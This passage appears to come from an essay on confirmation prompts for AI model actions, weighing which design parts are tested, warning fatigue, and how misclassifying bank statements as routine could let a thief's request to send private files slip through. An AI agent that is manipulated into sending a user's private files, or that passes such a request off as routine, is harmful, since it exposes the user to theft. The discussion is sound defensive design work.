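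Only part of this design has support from a study of AI assistants. Hossain and colleagues tested showing the user's instructions, the exact action and its consequence together. The selection step adapts designs from software installers, and the undo period and report button come from email. Nobody has tested the whole combination, with or without a false explanation.

A prompt this detailed could take half a minute to answer, so sixty a day would take half an hour. *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* cautions that badly designed security measures can reinforce the habit of "clicking without thinking". The product would therefore have to save this prompt for cases such as private files going to a new recipient. That works only if the software classifies the files as private. If it misclassified the bank statements as ordinary booking documents, the thief's request would appear as another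 routine prompt.
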